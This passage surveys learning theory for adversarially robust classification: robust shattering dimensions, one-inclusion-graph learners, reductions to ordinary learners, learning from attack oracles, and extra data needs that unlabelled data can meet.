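The second definition in the 2019 paper covers this case by allowing a different unaltered input for each label. H robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_k if each z_i has inputs x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ that meet two conditions. The adversary can turn either input into z_i, and for every way of labeling the points, some hypothesis in H outputs +1 on all of U(x_i⁺) whenever z_i is labeled +1 and −1 on all of U(x_i⁻) whenever z_i is labeled −1. The robust shattering dimension ρ is the largest such k. In the example, H robustly shatters all the middle numbers, with x₁⁺ = 0 and x₁⁻ = 2 for the first triple, so ρ is infinite.

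Whole-set shattering is the special case x_i⁺ = x_i⁻, so ρ is at least the whole-set dimension. The dimension ρ is at most d, because H also shatters the points z_i in the ordinary sense. All three numbers are equal when U(x) contains only x.

For ρ ≥ 2, Montasser and colleagues proved that every learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of

realizable: (ρ + log(1/δ)) / ε
agnostic: (ρ + log(1/δ)) / ε²

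examples. In the realizable proof, one pair x₁⁺, x₁⁻ supplies an example with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other ρ − 1 pairs share the remaining 8ε equally. A coin toss for each pair decides which of its two inputs appears. A sample of about ρ/(32ε) examples usually misses at least half of the rare pairs, and the learner is wrong on each missed pair with probability at least 1/2. Its average robust risk is then about 8ε · ½ · ½ = 2ε.

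A finite ρ is therefore necessary for learnability and a finite d is sufficient. The gap between them can be infinite, since the class of all functions has ρ = 1 against the all-powerful adversary. Whether a finite ρ is also sufficient was left open in 2019.

### The global one-inclusion graph

In 2022 Montasser and colleagues found a dimension that does decide learnability. It is defined using a graph whose edges represent every ambiguity a learner could face. For a fixed n, each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples, possibly with repeats, on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors. If two datasets share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples are (x, +1) and (x′, −1), an edge joins them for each z that is a perturbation of both x and x′.

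An edge represents the decision the learner faces when it has seen the n − 1 shared examples and receives z. The adversary may have started from x or from x′, and each case is consistent with some hypothesis in H. Orienting the edge toward one of the two datasets determines which label the learner outputs.

With only the first two triples and n = 2, the edges of the graph form a square:

```
{(0, +1), (10, +1)} ── z = 1 ── {(2, −1), (10, +1)}
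         │                               │
      z = 11                          z = 11
         │                               │
{(0, +1), (12, −1)} ── z = 1 ── {(2, −1), (12, −1)}
```

Four more datasets consist of one example repeated twice. They have no edges, because replacing one copy of (0, +1) with (2, −1) would give a dataset that no hypothesis fits robustly. If all the edges of the square point clockwise, they define this learner:

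| Training example | Altered test input | Dataset the edge points to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, +1) | 1 | {(2, −1), (10, +1)} | −1 |
| (2, −1) | 11 | {(2, −1), (12, −1)} | −1 |
| (12, −1) | 1 | {(0, +1), (12, −1)} | +1 |
| (0, +1) | 11 | {(0, +1), (10, +1)} | +1 |

In larger graphs, several unaltered inputs may have produced the same z. The learner lists every dataset it can form by adding to its training set a positive example that could have produced z, and does the same for negative examples. If only one label has any datasets, it outputs that label. If both do, every positive dataset shares an edge with every negative one, and the learner outputs the label of a dataset that wins its edges with all the listed datasets of the opposite label. Two datasets with opposite labels can't both do this, because the edge between them points only one way. If no dataset does, the learner outputs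 +1.

The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples that have at least one outgoing edge. It counts examples rather than edges because the adversary needs only one successful z per example. If all of an example's edges point inward, a learner trained on the other n − 1 examples predicts correctly at every z in that example's perturbation set. The adversarial out-degree therefore bounds the number of examples in the dataset on which the learner can be made to err when they are left out of training. By the symmetry argument used for bagging, the expected robust risk from n − 1 examples is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by n. In the square, each dataset has one outgoing edge, so the bound is 1/2. No other orientation gives a smaller bound, because every edge points out of some dataset.

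The classical one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm uses, changes with the test point, whereas the global graph depends only on H, U and n. A single orientation of the global graph, chosen before any data arrive, determines the prediction for every test point z.

### A learner close to the best possible

The learner from 2022 uses an orientation that minimizes the largest adversarial out-degree. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples.

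The proof turns an arbitrary learner A into an orientation. Take a dataset of 2n examples and train A on n random draws from it. Let p_t be the probability that A makes a robust error on example t, given that the draws missed it. If p_t is below 1/2, point all the edges of example t toward the dataset. This rule never points an edge in both directions. The two datasets joined by an edge differ in one example, so when the draws miss that example, A has the same training data in both cases. Its answer at z is wrong for one of the two, so the two error probabilities can't both be below 1/2. Every example with an outgoing edge has p_t ≥ 1/2, so the number of such examples is at most twice the sum of the p_t. The draws miss any given example with probability at least 1/2, so this sum is at most 4n times A's worst-case risk. The adversarial out-degree of this orientation is therefore at most 8n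 times that risk, and that of the best orientation is no larger.

This learner settles what is possible and isn't a practical method, since the graph is usually infinite.

### The dimension that decides learnability

Let g be the largest n for which the graph has a finite part that no orientation handles well: however its edges point, some dataset has an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. Montasser and colleagues proved that H is robustly learnable against U exactly when g is finite. In the realizable setting the required sample size is at least of order g/ε and at most of order

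(g log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

In the agnostic setting, the upper bound has ε² in place of ε. The 2022 paper's lower bound for this setting is the same as its realizable one, so it matches the upper bound's dependence on g but not on ε.

For the upper bound, suppose n is larger than g. Every finite part of the graph then has an orientation with adversarial out-degrees below n/3, and a selection principle from set theory combines these into an orientation of the whole graph. The resulting learner has an expected robust risk of at most 1/3. Boosting it for order log n rounds gives a vote determined by a small part of the sample, and the compression argument from the 2019 paper completes the proof. The proof of the lower bound puts most of the probability on one example of a hard dataset, as in the proof for ρ.

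With n triples, the graph contains an n-dimensional cube, with one dataset for each way of choosing the first or last number from every triple. Each dataset has n edges, one per example, and each edge is directed out of one of its two ends, so the average adversarial out-degree is n/2. Some dataset therefore has an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3 however the edges are directed, so g is infinite when there are infinitely many triples. Any k robustly shattered points produce a k-dimensional cube of the same kind, so ρ is at most g.

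Against the all-powerful adversary, all the examples in a robustly realizable dataset have the same label, so for n > 1 two datasets that share an example can't differ in the label of another. The graph therefore has no edges when n > 1, and g = 1. For the halfspaces with s protected features, the graph has an orientation with adversarial out-degrees of at most s whenever n > 3s, so g is at most 3s.

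### Learners that see U only at the training points

The graph learner needs access to the perturbation set of every input, but many robust learners use much less. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has access to H and the perturbation sets of its training examples but no other information about U. Their 2019 boosting learner is local, and so is adversarial training. Randomised smoothing isn't local, because it labels a test input by a vote over randomly perturbed copies of that input.

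Local learners can provably fail on problems that are trivial for a learner that knows U. The proof uses columns numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a top, a middle and a bottom point. Every hypothesis outputs +1 at the top points and −1 at the bottom ones, and H contains every labelling of the middle points. In each column, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can reach the middle point from the top or from the bottom, but never from both. The data are uniform over the top and bottom points of 3m columns.

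A local learner with m examples has no information about at least 2m columns. In each, it mislabels the middle point with probability 1/2 and so makes a robust error on one of the column's two examples. Each example has probability 1/(6m), so the expected robust risk is at least 2m · 1/(6m) · 1/2 = 1/6. The learner's expected robust risk must therefore be at least 1/6 for some fixed U. A learner that knows U labels each middle point according to which example the adversary can reach it from, and has zero robust risk without any data. The graph has no edges because no perturbation is reachable from examples with opposite labels. In the triples, the adversary could reach the middle number from both sides, so knowing U didn't help.

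Montasser's 2026 bagging learner is local too, since it uses U only when it calls RERM on training examples. Its guarantee doesn't conflict with the theorem, because H shatters all the middle points and so has infinite VC dimension. The gap remains when d is finite. With only 3m columns, d = 3m, and bagging learns from order d/ε examples. By the argument above, no local learner can get its expected robust risk below 1/6 for every U with d/3 examples, while the learner that knows U still needs none. Bagging is optimal when the sample size has to work for every U, but it may use more examples than necessary for a particular U.

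In the theorem, U is chosen after the learner is fixed, so the result is less relevant when U is something like a ball of known radius around every input. The learner's designer then knows the perturbations of test inputs in advance, but adversarial training still doesn't use them at prediction time.

The examples so far show how differently the measures behave:

| Class and adversary | d | v | Whole-set dimension | ρ | g | Learnable? |
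|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions, all-powerful adversary | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Halfspaces, s protected features | ∞ | order s | s | s | order s | yes |
| Infinitely many triples | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | no |
| Infinitely many columns | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Private points, all blocks | 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, but only improperly |

In the last row, no hypothesis outputs −1 on a whole interval, so a robustly realizable dataset never contains a negative example and the graph has no edges. The learner that always outputs +1 succeeds without data. Proper learning is impossible for this class, so g measures what improper learners can do.

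### Three conjectures

Computing g means considering every orientation of a possibly enormous graph, and the 2022 paper makes three conjectures about simpler quantities.

One conjecture was that g is at most of order d for every U. At the time, the best general bounds were of order d·d\* and v, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026. His bagging learner has an expected robust risk of order d/n for every U, and no learner can get below order g/n, so g can't exceed order d.

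Another conjecture is that the full-degree dimension can replace g and still give the right sample size for fixed ε and δ in the realizable setting. The full-degree dimension is the largest n for which the graph has a finite part where every example of every dataset has an edge, so its definition doesn't involve orientations. When U(x) contains only x, the only such parts are complete cubes, and the full-degree dimension is exactly d. With larger perturbation sets, one example can conflict with many others, and these parts can have more complicated shapes. A dataset may then share edges with many others, all pointing away from it, so averaging over datasets no longer shows that some adversarial out-degree must be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed the conjecture as an open problem in September 2026.

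The remaining conjecture is that ρ does not decide learnability, because for every n there is a problem with g ≥ n whose ρ stays below a fixed constant. Montasser and colleagues based this on learning with many labels, where the Natarajan dimension, which is also defined using cubes, does not decide learnability, but a dimension that allows the more complicated shapes does. The conjecture appears to be still open. If it is true, the 2019 lower bound on the sample size can be too small by an arbitrarily large factor.

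### Learners that a computer can run

A finite g guarantees that a learner exists as a mathematical function, but not that any program computes it. The selection principle in the proof gives no procedure for finding the orientation. Even verifying that g is at least n can be difficult. A finite part of the graph is enough to show this, but checking that part requires knowing whether a hypothesis gives the same label to every point in U(x). If U(x) is infinite, checking the hypothesis at finitely many points can't establish that it does.

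*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies robust learning when the learner must be a program and must output a classifier that a program can evaluate. The paper gives some simple sufficient conditions, but its main results are negative. Even when a program can check the perturbations, some classes have a computable ordinary learner and are robustly learnable without the computability requirements, yet have no computable robust learner.

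Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner showed that a computable robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to learn robustly. The loss may not be computable when U(x) is infinite, because a program that searches U(x) point by point will eventually find an error if there is one, but may never be able to confirm that there is none. The class with private points suggests why a computable loss may be unnecessary, since the learner that always outputs +1 never evaluates a loss. To show that it isn't sufficient, they found classes with a computable ordinary learner and a computable robust loss for which no program carries out RERM in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting, a program that can list the hypotheses in H can stop at the first one with no robust training errors. In the agnostic setting, the lowest achievable number of errors is unknown, so even a program that can evaluate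 each hypothesis can't tell whether a better one comes later in the list.

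## Can a robust learner be built from an ordinary learner, or without knowing the perturbations?

Most of the learners described so far call RERM, so they need a training procedure that already handles every perturbation of every training example. Most existing training code minimises only ordinary error. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) asked whether a robust learner can be built using only black-box access to an ordinary PAC learner. They assume the realizable setting and at most k perturbations per example. Their learner is given the perturbation sets of its training examples, so it is local in the sense of the last section.

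### Boosting an ordinary learner twice

A simple approach is to add every perturbation of each example to the training set and train the ordinary learner on the result. This works if the ordinary learner is exact ERM and can process the whole inflated set, because a hypothesis with no errors on the inflated set has no robust errors on the original data. But a PAC learner is only guaranteed to have small error, which may not be enough. If each example has k = 1,000 perturbations, a hypothesis that mislabels 0.1% of the inflated set can make a robust error on every example.

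The reduction therefore uses boosting at two levels. The inner stage inflates a small set of training examples. In each round, the ordinary learner receives a random sample of the weighted inflated points and returns a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a third of the weight. The number of rounds is on the order of the logarithm of the number of inflated points. As in the 2019 learner, a majority vote over a random selection of order d\* of these hypotheses is then correct at every inflated point. This vote has no robust errors on the small set, so the inner stage performs RERM on that set.

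The outer stage boosts over the whole inflated training set and uses the inner stage as its learner. In each round, it draws a sample of inflated points, replaces each one with the training example it came from, and passes those examples to the inner stage. This replacement is necessary because the proof uses the compression argument from 2019, which requires a small number of original training examples to determine the final vote.

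The inner votes belong to a class of VC dimension at most of order d·d\* log d\*, and the outer stage keeps order d\* log d\* of them. Order D = d·d\*² log² d\* examples therefore determine the final classifier. The reduction needs on the order of

examples: (D log(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε
calls to the ordinary learner: log²(nk) + log(1/δ).

Here d and d\* describe the hypotheses that the ordinary learner can return, which may lie outside H. The number of examples doesn't depend on k, whereas in earlier reductions the numbers of examples and calls both grew faster than k.

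Montasser pointed out in 2026 that all such reductions work by building a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), so bagging can replace the outer stage. Applying the bagging bound to the class of inner votes reduces D log(D/ε) to order d·d\* log d\*. With exact ERM on the inflated data, the bound is the ordinary rate.

### Why the calls grow with log k

Montasser and colleagues also proved that no reduction can avoid the dependence on k altogether. For some adversary, every reduction needs at least

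log k / log(2/ε)

calls for some class and some ordinary learner of accuracy ε, even if the learner's hypotheses have VC dimension 1 and the training set contains up to k⁹/8 examples.

The proof puts the target at the end of a chain of hypotheses. Suppose each perturbation set has k = 1,000,000 points. The first hypothesis mislabels 5% of every set, or 50,000 points. The second corrects all but a random 5% of those mistakes and leaves 2,500, the third leaves 125 and the fourth about 6. The ordinary learner returns the first hypothesis in the chain whose error on the data it receives is at most ε = 10%. The reduction has no information about which mistakes the next hypothesis will leave, so the next hypothesis has an expected error of at most 5% on any data the reduction constructs. By Markov's inequality, its error is at most 10% with probability at least 1/2, so each call may advance only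 one step along the chain. After four such calls, every perturbation set still contains mistakes, any one of which is enough for the adversary to cause an error.

The CIFAR-10 adversary described earlier has log₂ k ≈ 12,557. At that size and ε = 0.05, the lower bound is about 2,400 calls, while log² k in the upper bound is roughly 10⁸. Running time is a bigger obstacle, because boosting has to store a weight for every perturbation, and 17^3072 images are too many to list. Montasser and colleagues show that a procedure for sampling perturbations according to the boosting weights would avoid the list, but each U would need its own sampler.

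### Boosting a learner that is rarely robust

Many training methods produce classifiers that have low ordinary error but are robust on only part of the distribution. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, showed how to boost such a method in the realizable setting. Their barely robust learner returns a hypothesis h with low ordinary risk that is robust for at least a fraction β of inputs x, meaning that h gives the same label to x and to every unaltered input that shares a perturbation with x. If U(x) is a ball of radius r, these inputs form a ball of radius 2r around x.

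The larger radius makes it possible to tell where h can be trusted. Given a possibly altered input z, the boosted classifier evaluates h on every input from which the adversary could have produced z. If h gives them all the same label, the boosted classifier outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. Suppose h is constant within 2r of x and the adversary moves x to z. Every input the boosted classifier checks lies within r of z, and therefore within 2r of x, so it doesn't abstain. Whenever it outputs a label, that label is h(x), because x is one of the inputs it checks.

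The algorithm trains h₁, then trains h₂ only on examples on which the adversary can make h₁ abstain, and so on. Each round removes at least a fraction β of the remaining probability, so ln(2/ε)/β rounds leave at most ε/2. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is 30 rounds. At test time, the first hypothesis that doesn't abstain decides the label. The barely robust learner must have an ordinary risk of at most βε/2 in each round, which is 0.5% here.

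If β is above 1/2, robustness on U(x) itself is enough, because standard boosting then applies. Blum and colleagues proved that it is not enough when β = 1/2. In the example of the triples from the last section, a learner that gives every middle number the more common label in the sample makes no ordinary errors and is robust on at least about half of the distribution. But with infinitely many triples, no learner can guarantee a robust risk below 1/2 by any fixed margin. Requiring robustness on the larger set is also no stronger than necessary, since any learner with robust risk ε can be converted into a barely robust learner with β = (1 − ε)/2.

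Using this method on a trained network would require checking the network's label throughout a ball around every test input, which is as hard as certifying robustness. The network would also have to be robust at twice the target radius.

### When no hypothesis is robust on every example

In the agnostic setting, even exact ERM can fail on inflated data, because it minimizes the number of misclassified perturbations, while the robust loss is the number of examples with at least one misclassified perturbation. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, give an example with thresholds. There are 100 positive and 100 negative examples, with 100 perturbations each. Each of 99 positive examples has one perturbation at 0, and one negative example has all 100 of its perturbations at 0. Every other perturbation is far from 0 on the correct side.

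| Threshold | Wrong perturbations | Examples with a robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 99 | 99 of 200 |
| Just below 0 | 100 | 1 of 200 |

ERM chooses the first threshold, whose robust error is 99 times as high.

The remedy is an algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire published in 2015. Every example keeps the same total weight, which the algorithm divides among its perturbations. After each call to ERM, it shifts weight within each example towards the perturbations that the new hypothesis got wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues extended the analysis to infinite classes and proved that after 32 ln k/ε² calls, a majority vote has a robust risk of at most

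2L + ε,

where L is the lowest robust risk in H. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this takes about 22,100 calls. The sample size is of order d log² k/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor and a term in δ.

The guarantee of 2L is useful only when L is small. If L is 0.3, the guarantee is 0.6, which is worse than predicting the same label for every input. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the factor of 2 by learning a cut-off for the vote, but their learner calls RERM.

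Ahmadi and colleagues had patch attacks in mind, in which someone sticks a printed pattern onto an object. The number of possible patterns is enormous, but an existing defence, PatchCleanser, works by covering parts of the image with masks. A classifier that is correct under every pair of masks is safe from every pattern. The number of mask pairs is only polynomial in the size of the image, so a finite k is realistic here.

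### Learning from attacks

Often nobody can write U down. For instance, a designer may want protection against "changes that a person wouldn't notice". Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied learners that find out about U only through attacks. In their first model, the learner can submit a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y) to a perfect attack oracle, which either certifies that f is right on all of U(x) or returns a z in U(x) that f gets wrong.

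An ordinary learner isn't enough in this model. The 2020 paper showed that even with ERM, a learner may need at least k calls to the oracle. An online learner, which receives examples one at a time, predicts each label before seeing it, and updates its classifier after a mistake, does better. The number of mistakes it must make depends on the Littlestone dimension of H, written ℓ.

The Littlestone dimension ℓ is defined using complete binary trees with a point at each node, where the two branches below a node stand for the labels +1 and −1. It is the largest depth of such a tree for which, on every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in H gives the points the labels along the path. Nick Littlestone proved in 1987 that the best online learner makes at most ℓ mistakes on any sequence that some hypothesis in H labels correctly. Shattering is the special case where every node at the same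 depth has the same point, so ℓ is at least d.

For thresholds, d = 1, but ℓ can be far larger. With eight possible thresholds, each node can halve the number remaining, from eight to four to two to one, so ℓ = 3. With N thresholds, ℓ is log₂ N rounded down, and with thresholds anywhere on the real line, ℓ is infinite.

### Two examples and many attacks

The same halving process determines how many attacks a learner needs. Suppose the points are the whole numbers from 0 to 8, and the data contain only a negative example at 0 and a positive example at 8, each with probability 1/2. The true threshold θ is a whole number from 1 to 8. The adversary can move the positive example to any point from θ to 8 and the negative example to any point below θ. A classifier that is wrong at any of the nine points has robust risk at least 1/2, so the learner must find θ exactly.

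The two examples reveal nothing about θ, and more data would only repeat them. Suppose the oracle always returns the successful perturbation closest to the original input. If θ = 3, the learner can proceed as follows by asking for attacks on the positive example:

| Threshold submitted | Oracle's answer | Values of θ still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 is a successful attack | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | certified | 3 and 4 |
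| 4 | 3 is a successful attack | 3 |

The oracle has only two possible answers for any classifier the learner submits, so T calls can distinguish at most 2^T thresholds. With a million thresholds, the learner needs 20 calls. On the real line, no fixed number of calls is enough, even though the learner knows the whole distribution of unaltered examples. The VC dimension limits how many examples the learner needs, but here the learner lacks information about U, which it can get only from attacks.

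Montasser and colleagues found a version of this example in every class, because a class with large ℓ contains at least about log₂ ℓ thresholds. Every class therefore needs at least on the order of log log ℓ calls, and thresholds need on the order of ℓ. They left open whether every class needs on the order of ℓ calls. A finite ℓ is also sufficient, so in this model H is robustly learnable for every U exactly when ℓ is finite.

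The simplest learner goes through the training set repeatedly, using the oracle to attack the current classifier on each example. Whenever an attack succeeds, it passes the altered input and its correct label to an online learner, which updates the classifier. After at most ℓ updates, a full pass produces no successful attack, so the classifier has no robust errors on the training set. This method can again be used in place of RERM. Its sample size depends on ℓ, but the 2021 paper also gives a boosted learner whose sample size depends only on d and d\*. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the terms in δ.

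| Learner | Robust risk | Examples | Attack calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling, realizable | ε | ℓ/ε | ℓ²/ε |
| Boosting, realizable | ε | d·d\*²/ε | at least 2^(d²d\*²) · ℓ |
| Weighted vote, agnostic | 2L + ε | ℓ/ε² | ℓ²/ε⁴ |
| Boosting, agnostic | L + ε | d·d\*²/ε² | at least 2^n · ℓ |

The entries for boosting are proved upper bounds. For halfspaces with d = d\* = 10, the exponent d²d\*² is already 10,000. The bounds are exponential because the 2021 learner, like the 2019 one, runs its substitute for RERM on every small subset of the training set. Bagging avoids this in the realizable setting. Montasser states the new bound as a polynomial in d and d\*, times ℓ. The threshold example shows that the factor ℓ can't be removed in general.

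### When U belongs to a known family

The threshold example allows U to be almost anything. A designer often knows more, such as that the adversary moves inputs within a ball of unknown radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies learners that know a family containing the true U.

One perturbation map in the family is smaller than another, relative to H, if every hypothesis's margin region under the first lies inside its margin region under the second. This holds whenever the perturbation sets are nested, as balls of increasing radius are. Lechner and colleagues proved that if any two maps in the family can be compared in this way, a finite d is enough in the realizable setting, without an attack oracle. The learner can look for the largest map under which some hypothesis has no robust training errors. Some hypothesis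 also has no robust training errors under the true map U, so the chosen map is at least as large as U. A hypothesis with no robust training errors under the chosen map therefore has none under U.

In the agnostic setting, this strategy fails, as does every other strategy that uses only examples. The six points from the first section show why. Suppose the radius is either 0.4 or 1. A classifier with zero robust risk at radius 0.4 must output −1 near 4.5 and +1 near 5.5, so at radius 1 it makes robust errors on both points. The lowest possible risk at radius 1 is 1/6, which requires a robust error on one of the two points. Every classifier is therefore at least 1/6 worse than the best threshold at one of the radii, and the learner cannot tell which radius is the true one from any number of examples. It can find out with a single call to a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits the threshold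 5 with the example at 4.5, and the oracle certifies it only if the radius is 0.4.

Lechner and colleagues proved that with such an oracle, every class with finite d is learnable in the agnostic setting if the family is ordered or is a union of finitely many ordered families. For example, the family is a union of two ordered families if the adversary either rotates an image by up to an unknown angle or shifts it by up to an unknown distance. The number of calls doesn't depend on ℓ, so thresholds on the real line are learnable again.

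The learner also doesn't need the oracle if it can abstain on altered inputs without penalty, even if abstaining on an unaltered input still counts as an error. In the realizable setting, it can train one classifier for each ordered family and answer only where they all agree. Some problems can be learned this way but not without abstaining, even with a perfect attack oracle. But abstaining may be of little use to a system that must always act, such as a car approaching a sign.

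### Attackers that miss

A perfect attack oracle must be able to establish that no successful perturbation exists, which is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. The usual attack on neural networks, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the network's loss while keeping it inside U(x). PGD can miss a successful perturbation, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The boosted learner from 2021 requires an even stronger oracle, because it submits artificial classifiers outside H to discover new kinds of perturbation, and the oracle must handle those classifiers perfectly too.

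The 2021 paper has two models that allow imperfect attackers. In one, the learner faces a live attacker after deploying its classifier. After each successful attack, it sees the altered input and the correct label, and updates the classifier. In the realizable setting, an optimal online learner suffers at most ℓ successful attacks from any attacker, because each one is a mistake in Littlestone's sense. In the threshold example, an attacker can force on the order of log N successes against N thresholds. The model assumes that someone notices every successful attack, finds the right label and updates the classifier before the next one. It also treats ℓ successful attacks as acceptable. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, counting the possible networks shows only that ℓ is at most 16 million.

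In the other model, the learner can train against a fixed attack algorithm before deployment. It runs an online learner, attacks the current classifier on one new example after another, and stops when a classifier withstands (1/ε) log(ℓ/δ) attacks in a row. With ℓ = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 152 attacks. If some hypothesis in H always withstands the attacker, about 6,100 examples are enough to find such a classifier. With probability at least 99%, the attacker succeeds against it on at most 5% of new examples.

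This guarantee covers only the attack algorithm used in training. A stronger algorithm may succeed much more often on the same perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues suggest that the method could at least speed up the response to new attacks, since it turns any attack into a defence against it. They leave open whether a learner trained against one imperfect attacker can have a guarantee against a different one.

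## Does robustness need more data on particular distributions, and can unlabelled data supply it?

A robust learner needs no more data than an ordinary one on the hardest distributions, but on some much easier ones it needs many more examples than the handful that ordinary learning takes. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this gap exists for a mixture of two Gaussian distributions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

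In their model, each input has p entries. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + σg,

where μ is a vector of length √p that the learner doesn't know, and g consists of p independent standard normal numbers. In the simplest case, every entry of μ is +1 or −1. The noise level σ is a small constant times p^(1/4), so when p is large a single entry of x carries almost no information about the label. The adversary can change every entry by up to r.

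### Noise that no longer cancels

The learner estimates μ by ŵ, the average of y_i x_i over its n examples, and labels x with the sign of ŵ·x. Each entry of ŵ is the matching entry of μ plus an error of typical size σ/√n. In ŵ·x, the contributions of μ all have the same sign and add up to about p, while the errors have random signs and mostly cancel. One example can therefore be enough for ordinary accuracy.

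The adversary prevents the cancellation. It moves each entry of x by r in the direction that lowers y(ŵ·x), for a total reduction of r times the sum of the absolute values of ŵ's entries. Absolute values can't cancel, so the estimation noise adds up across all p coordinates. With one example, a typical entry of ŵ has size about σ, and the total reduction is about 0.8rσp against a signal of p. With n examples, the signal exceeds the reduction only if rσ/√n is below a constant, so n must be of order r²σ², or r²√p.

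For a given ŵ, the two errors are exactly

ordinary: Φ(−ŵ·μ / (σ‖ŵ‖₂))
robust: Φ(−(ŵ·μ − r‖ŵ‖₁) / (σ‖ŵ‖₂)),

where ‖ŵ‖₂ is the length of ŵ and ‖ŵ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. Take p = 1,000,000, σ = p^(1/4)/2 ≈ 15.8 and r = 1/4. With one example, the ordinary error is typically about 0.003%, but the robust error is almost 100%. It takes 15 examples to bring the robust error below 1%. At p = 100,000,000 it takes 117, and the growth approaches a factor of 10 for every hundredfold increase in p.

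Schmidt and colleagues proved that order r²√p examples suffice for r between p^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range, one example is enough even for robust accuracy. They also proved that no learner of any kind can do much better. Suppose μ itself comes from a standard normal distribution. Given the training data, a new positive example then has a normal distribution around some vector z̄, and a new negative example has the same distribution around −z̄. If no entry of z̄ is larger than r, the adversary can subtract z̄ from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then look identical, and every classifier has an expected robust error of at least 1/2. The attack works with high probability while n is below order

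r²√p / log p.

The logarithm and the constants matter at realistic sizes. For p = 100,000,000 and the same σ and r, the argument shows that every learner given four examples has an expected robust error of at least 48%, but with ten examples it gives almost no lower bound. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the classifier because z̄ depends only on the training data, so the same perturbation for each class works against every learner.

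### Binary data and the 2018 experiments

How many more examples robustness needs depends on the distribution. In a second model, the entries of x are +1 or −1, and each agrees with the corresponding entry of yμ slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy. But a learner can first round every entry of the altered input to the nearer of +1 and −1. This undoes any change smaller than 1 in each entry, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

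Schmidt and colleagues compared these predictions with image data. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and fixed rounding filters greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust accuracy. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images are in colour. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

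"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" suggests that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly. But its experiments all used adversarial training, so they can't show whether a different learner would need fewer images.

### How the gap fits the worst-case theorem

The distribution-free rate is a ceiling that already grows with d. Halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin have d = p, and the best of them has almost no robust error on the Gaussian mixture. For p = 1,000,000, r = 1/4 and a target error of 1%, the numbers of examples are:

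| | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| This Gaussian mixture | 1 | 15 |
| Hardest distribution, up to constants | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Robustness multiplies the requirement by 15 on the easy distribution, but both numbers remain far below the ceiling. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention the 2018 result as a contrast to their own, and the two are compatible. Schmidt and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether on the order of p examples, which are enough for ordinary learning of a halfspace, are also enough for learning one robustly. Cullina and colleagues' formula for halfspaces, v = p + 1, published the same year, implies that they are for fixed ε and δ.

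The gap can also be as large as the upper bound allows. One example uses m of the earlier triples of whole numbers, such as 0, 1 and 2. The hypotheses differ only on the middle numbers, so d = m. If the data contain only first and last numbers, ordinary learning needs no examples, but robust learning needs on the order of m/ε in the worst case.

The labels in those examples are redundant. Every hypothesis gives 0 the same label, so the input 0 alone is enough to determine that the learner should label 1 positive.

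### Self-training

Unlabelled inputs help in the Gaussian model for a similar reason. A few labelled examples are enough to label new inputs correctly most of the time, and the learner then needs only a more precise estimate of μ. In self-training, the learner trains a first classifier on the labelled examples, uses it to give the unlabelled inputs "pseudo-labels", and trains a final classifier on the result.

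Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, set σ² = √(p·n₀), so that n₀ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most 1/3. For r below 1/2 and p much larger than n₀/r⁴, either of the following brings the expected robust error down to 0.1%:

supervised: 4r²√(p·n₀) labelled examples
self-training: n₀ labelled examples and 288r²√(p·n₀) unlabelled inputs.

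Self-training uses up to 72 times as many inputs, but the number of labels no longer grows with p. It works even though up to a third of the pseudo-labels may be wrong. Each wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ to the average instead of μ, which makes the signal smaller but doesn't change its direction. The proof shows that at least a sixth of the signal typically remains, while the noise shrinks as the unlabelled sample grows. The sign of ŵ·x depends only on the direction of ŵ, not its length.

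Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues independently proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) that a single label and on the order of r²√p unlabelled inputs are enough to reach a robust error of 1% when there is less noise (σ ≤ p^(1/4)/32).

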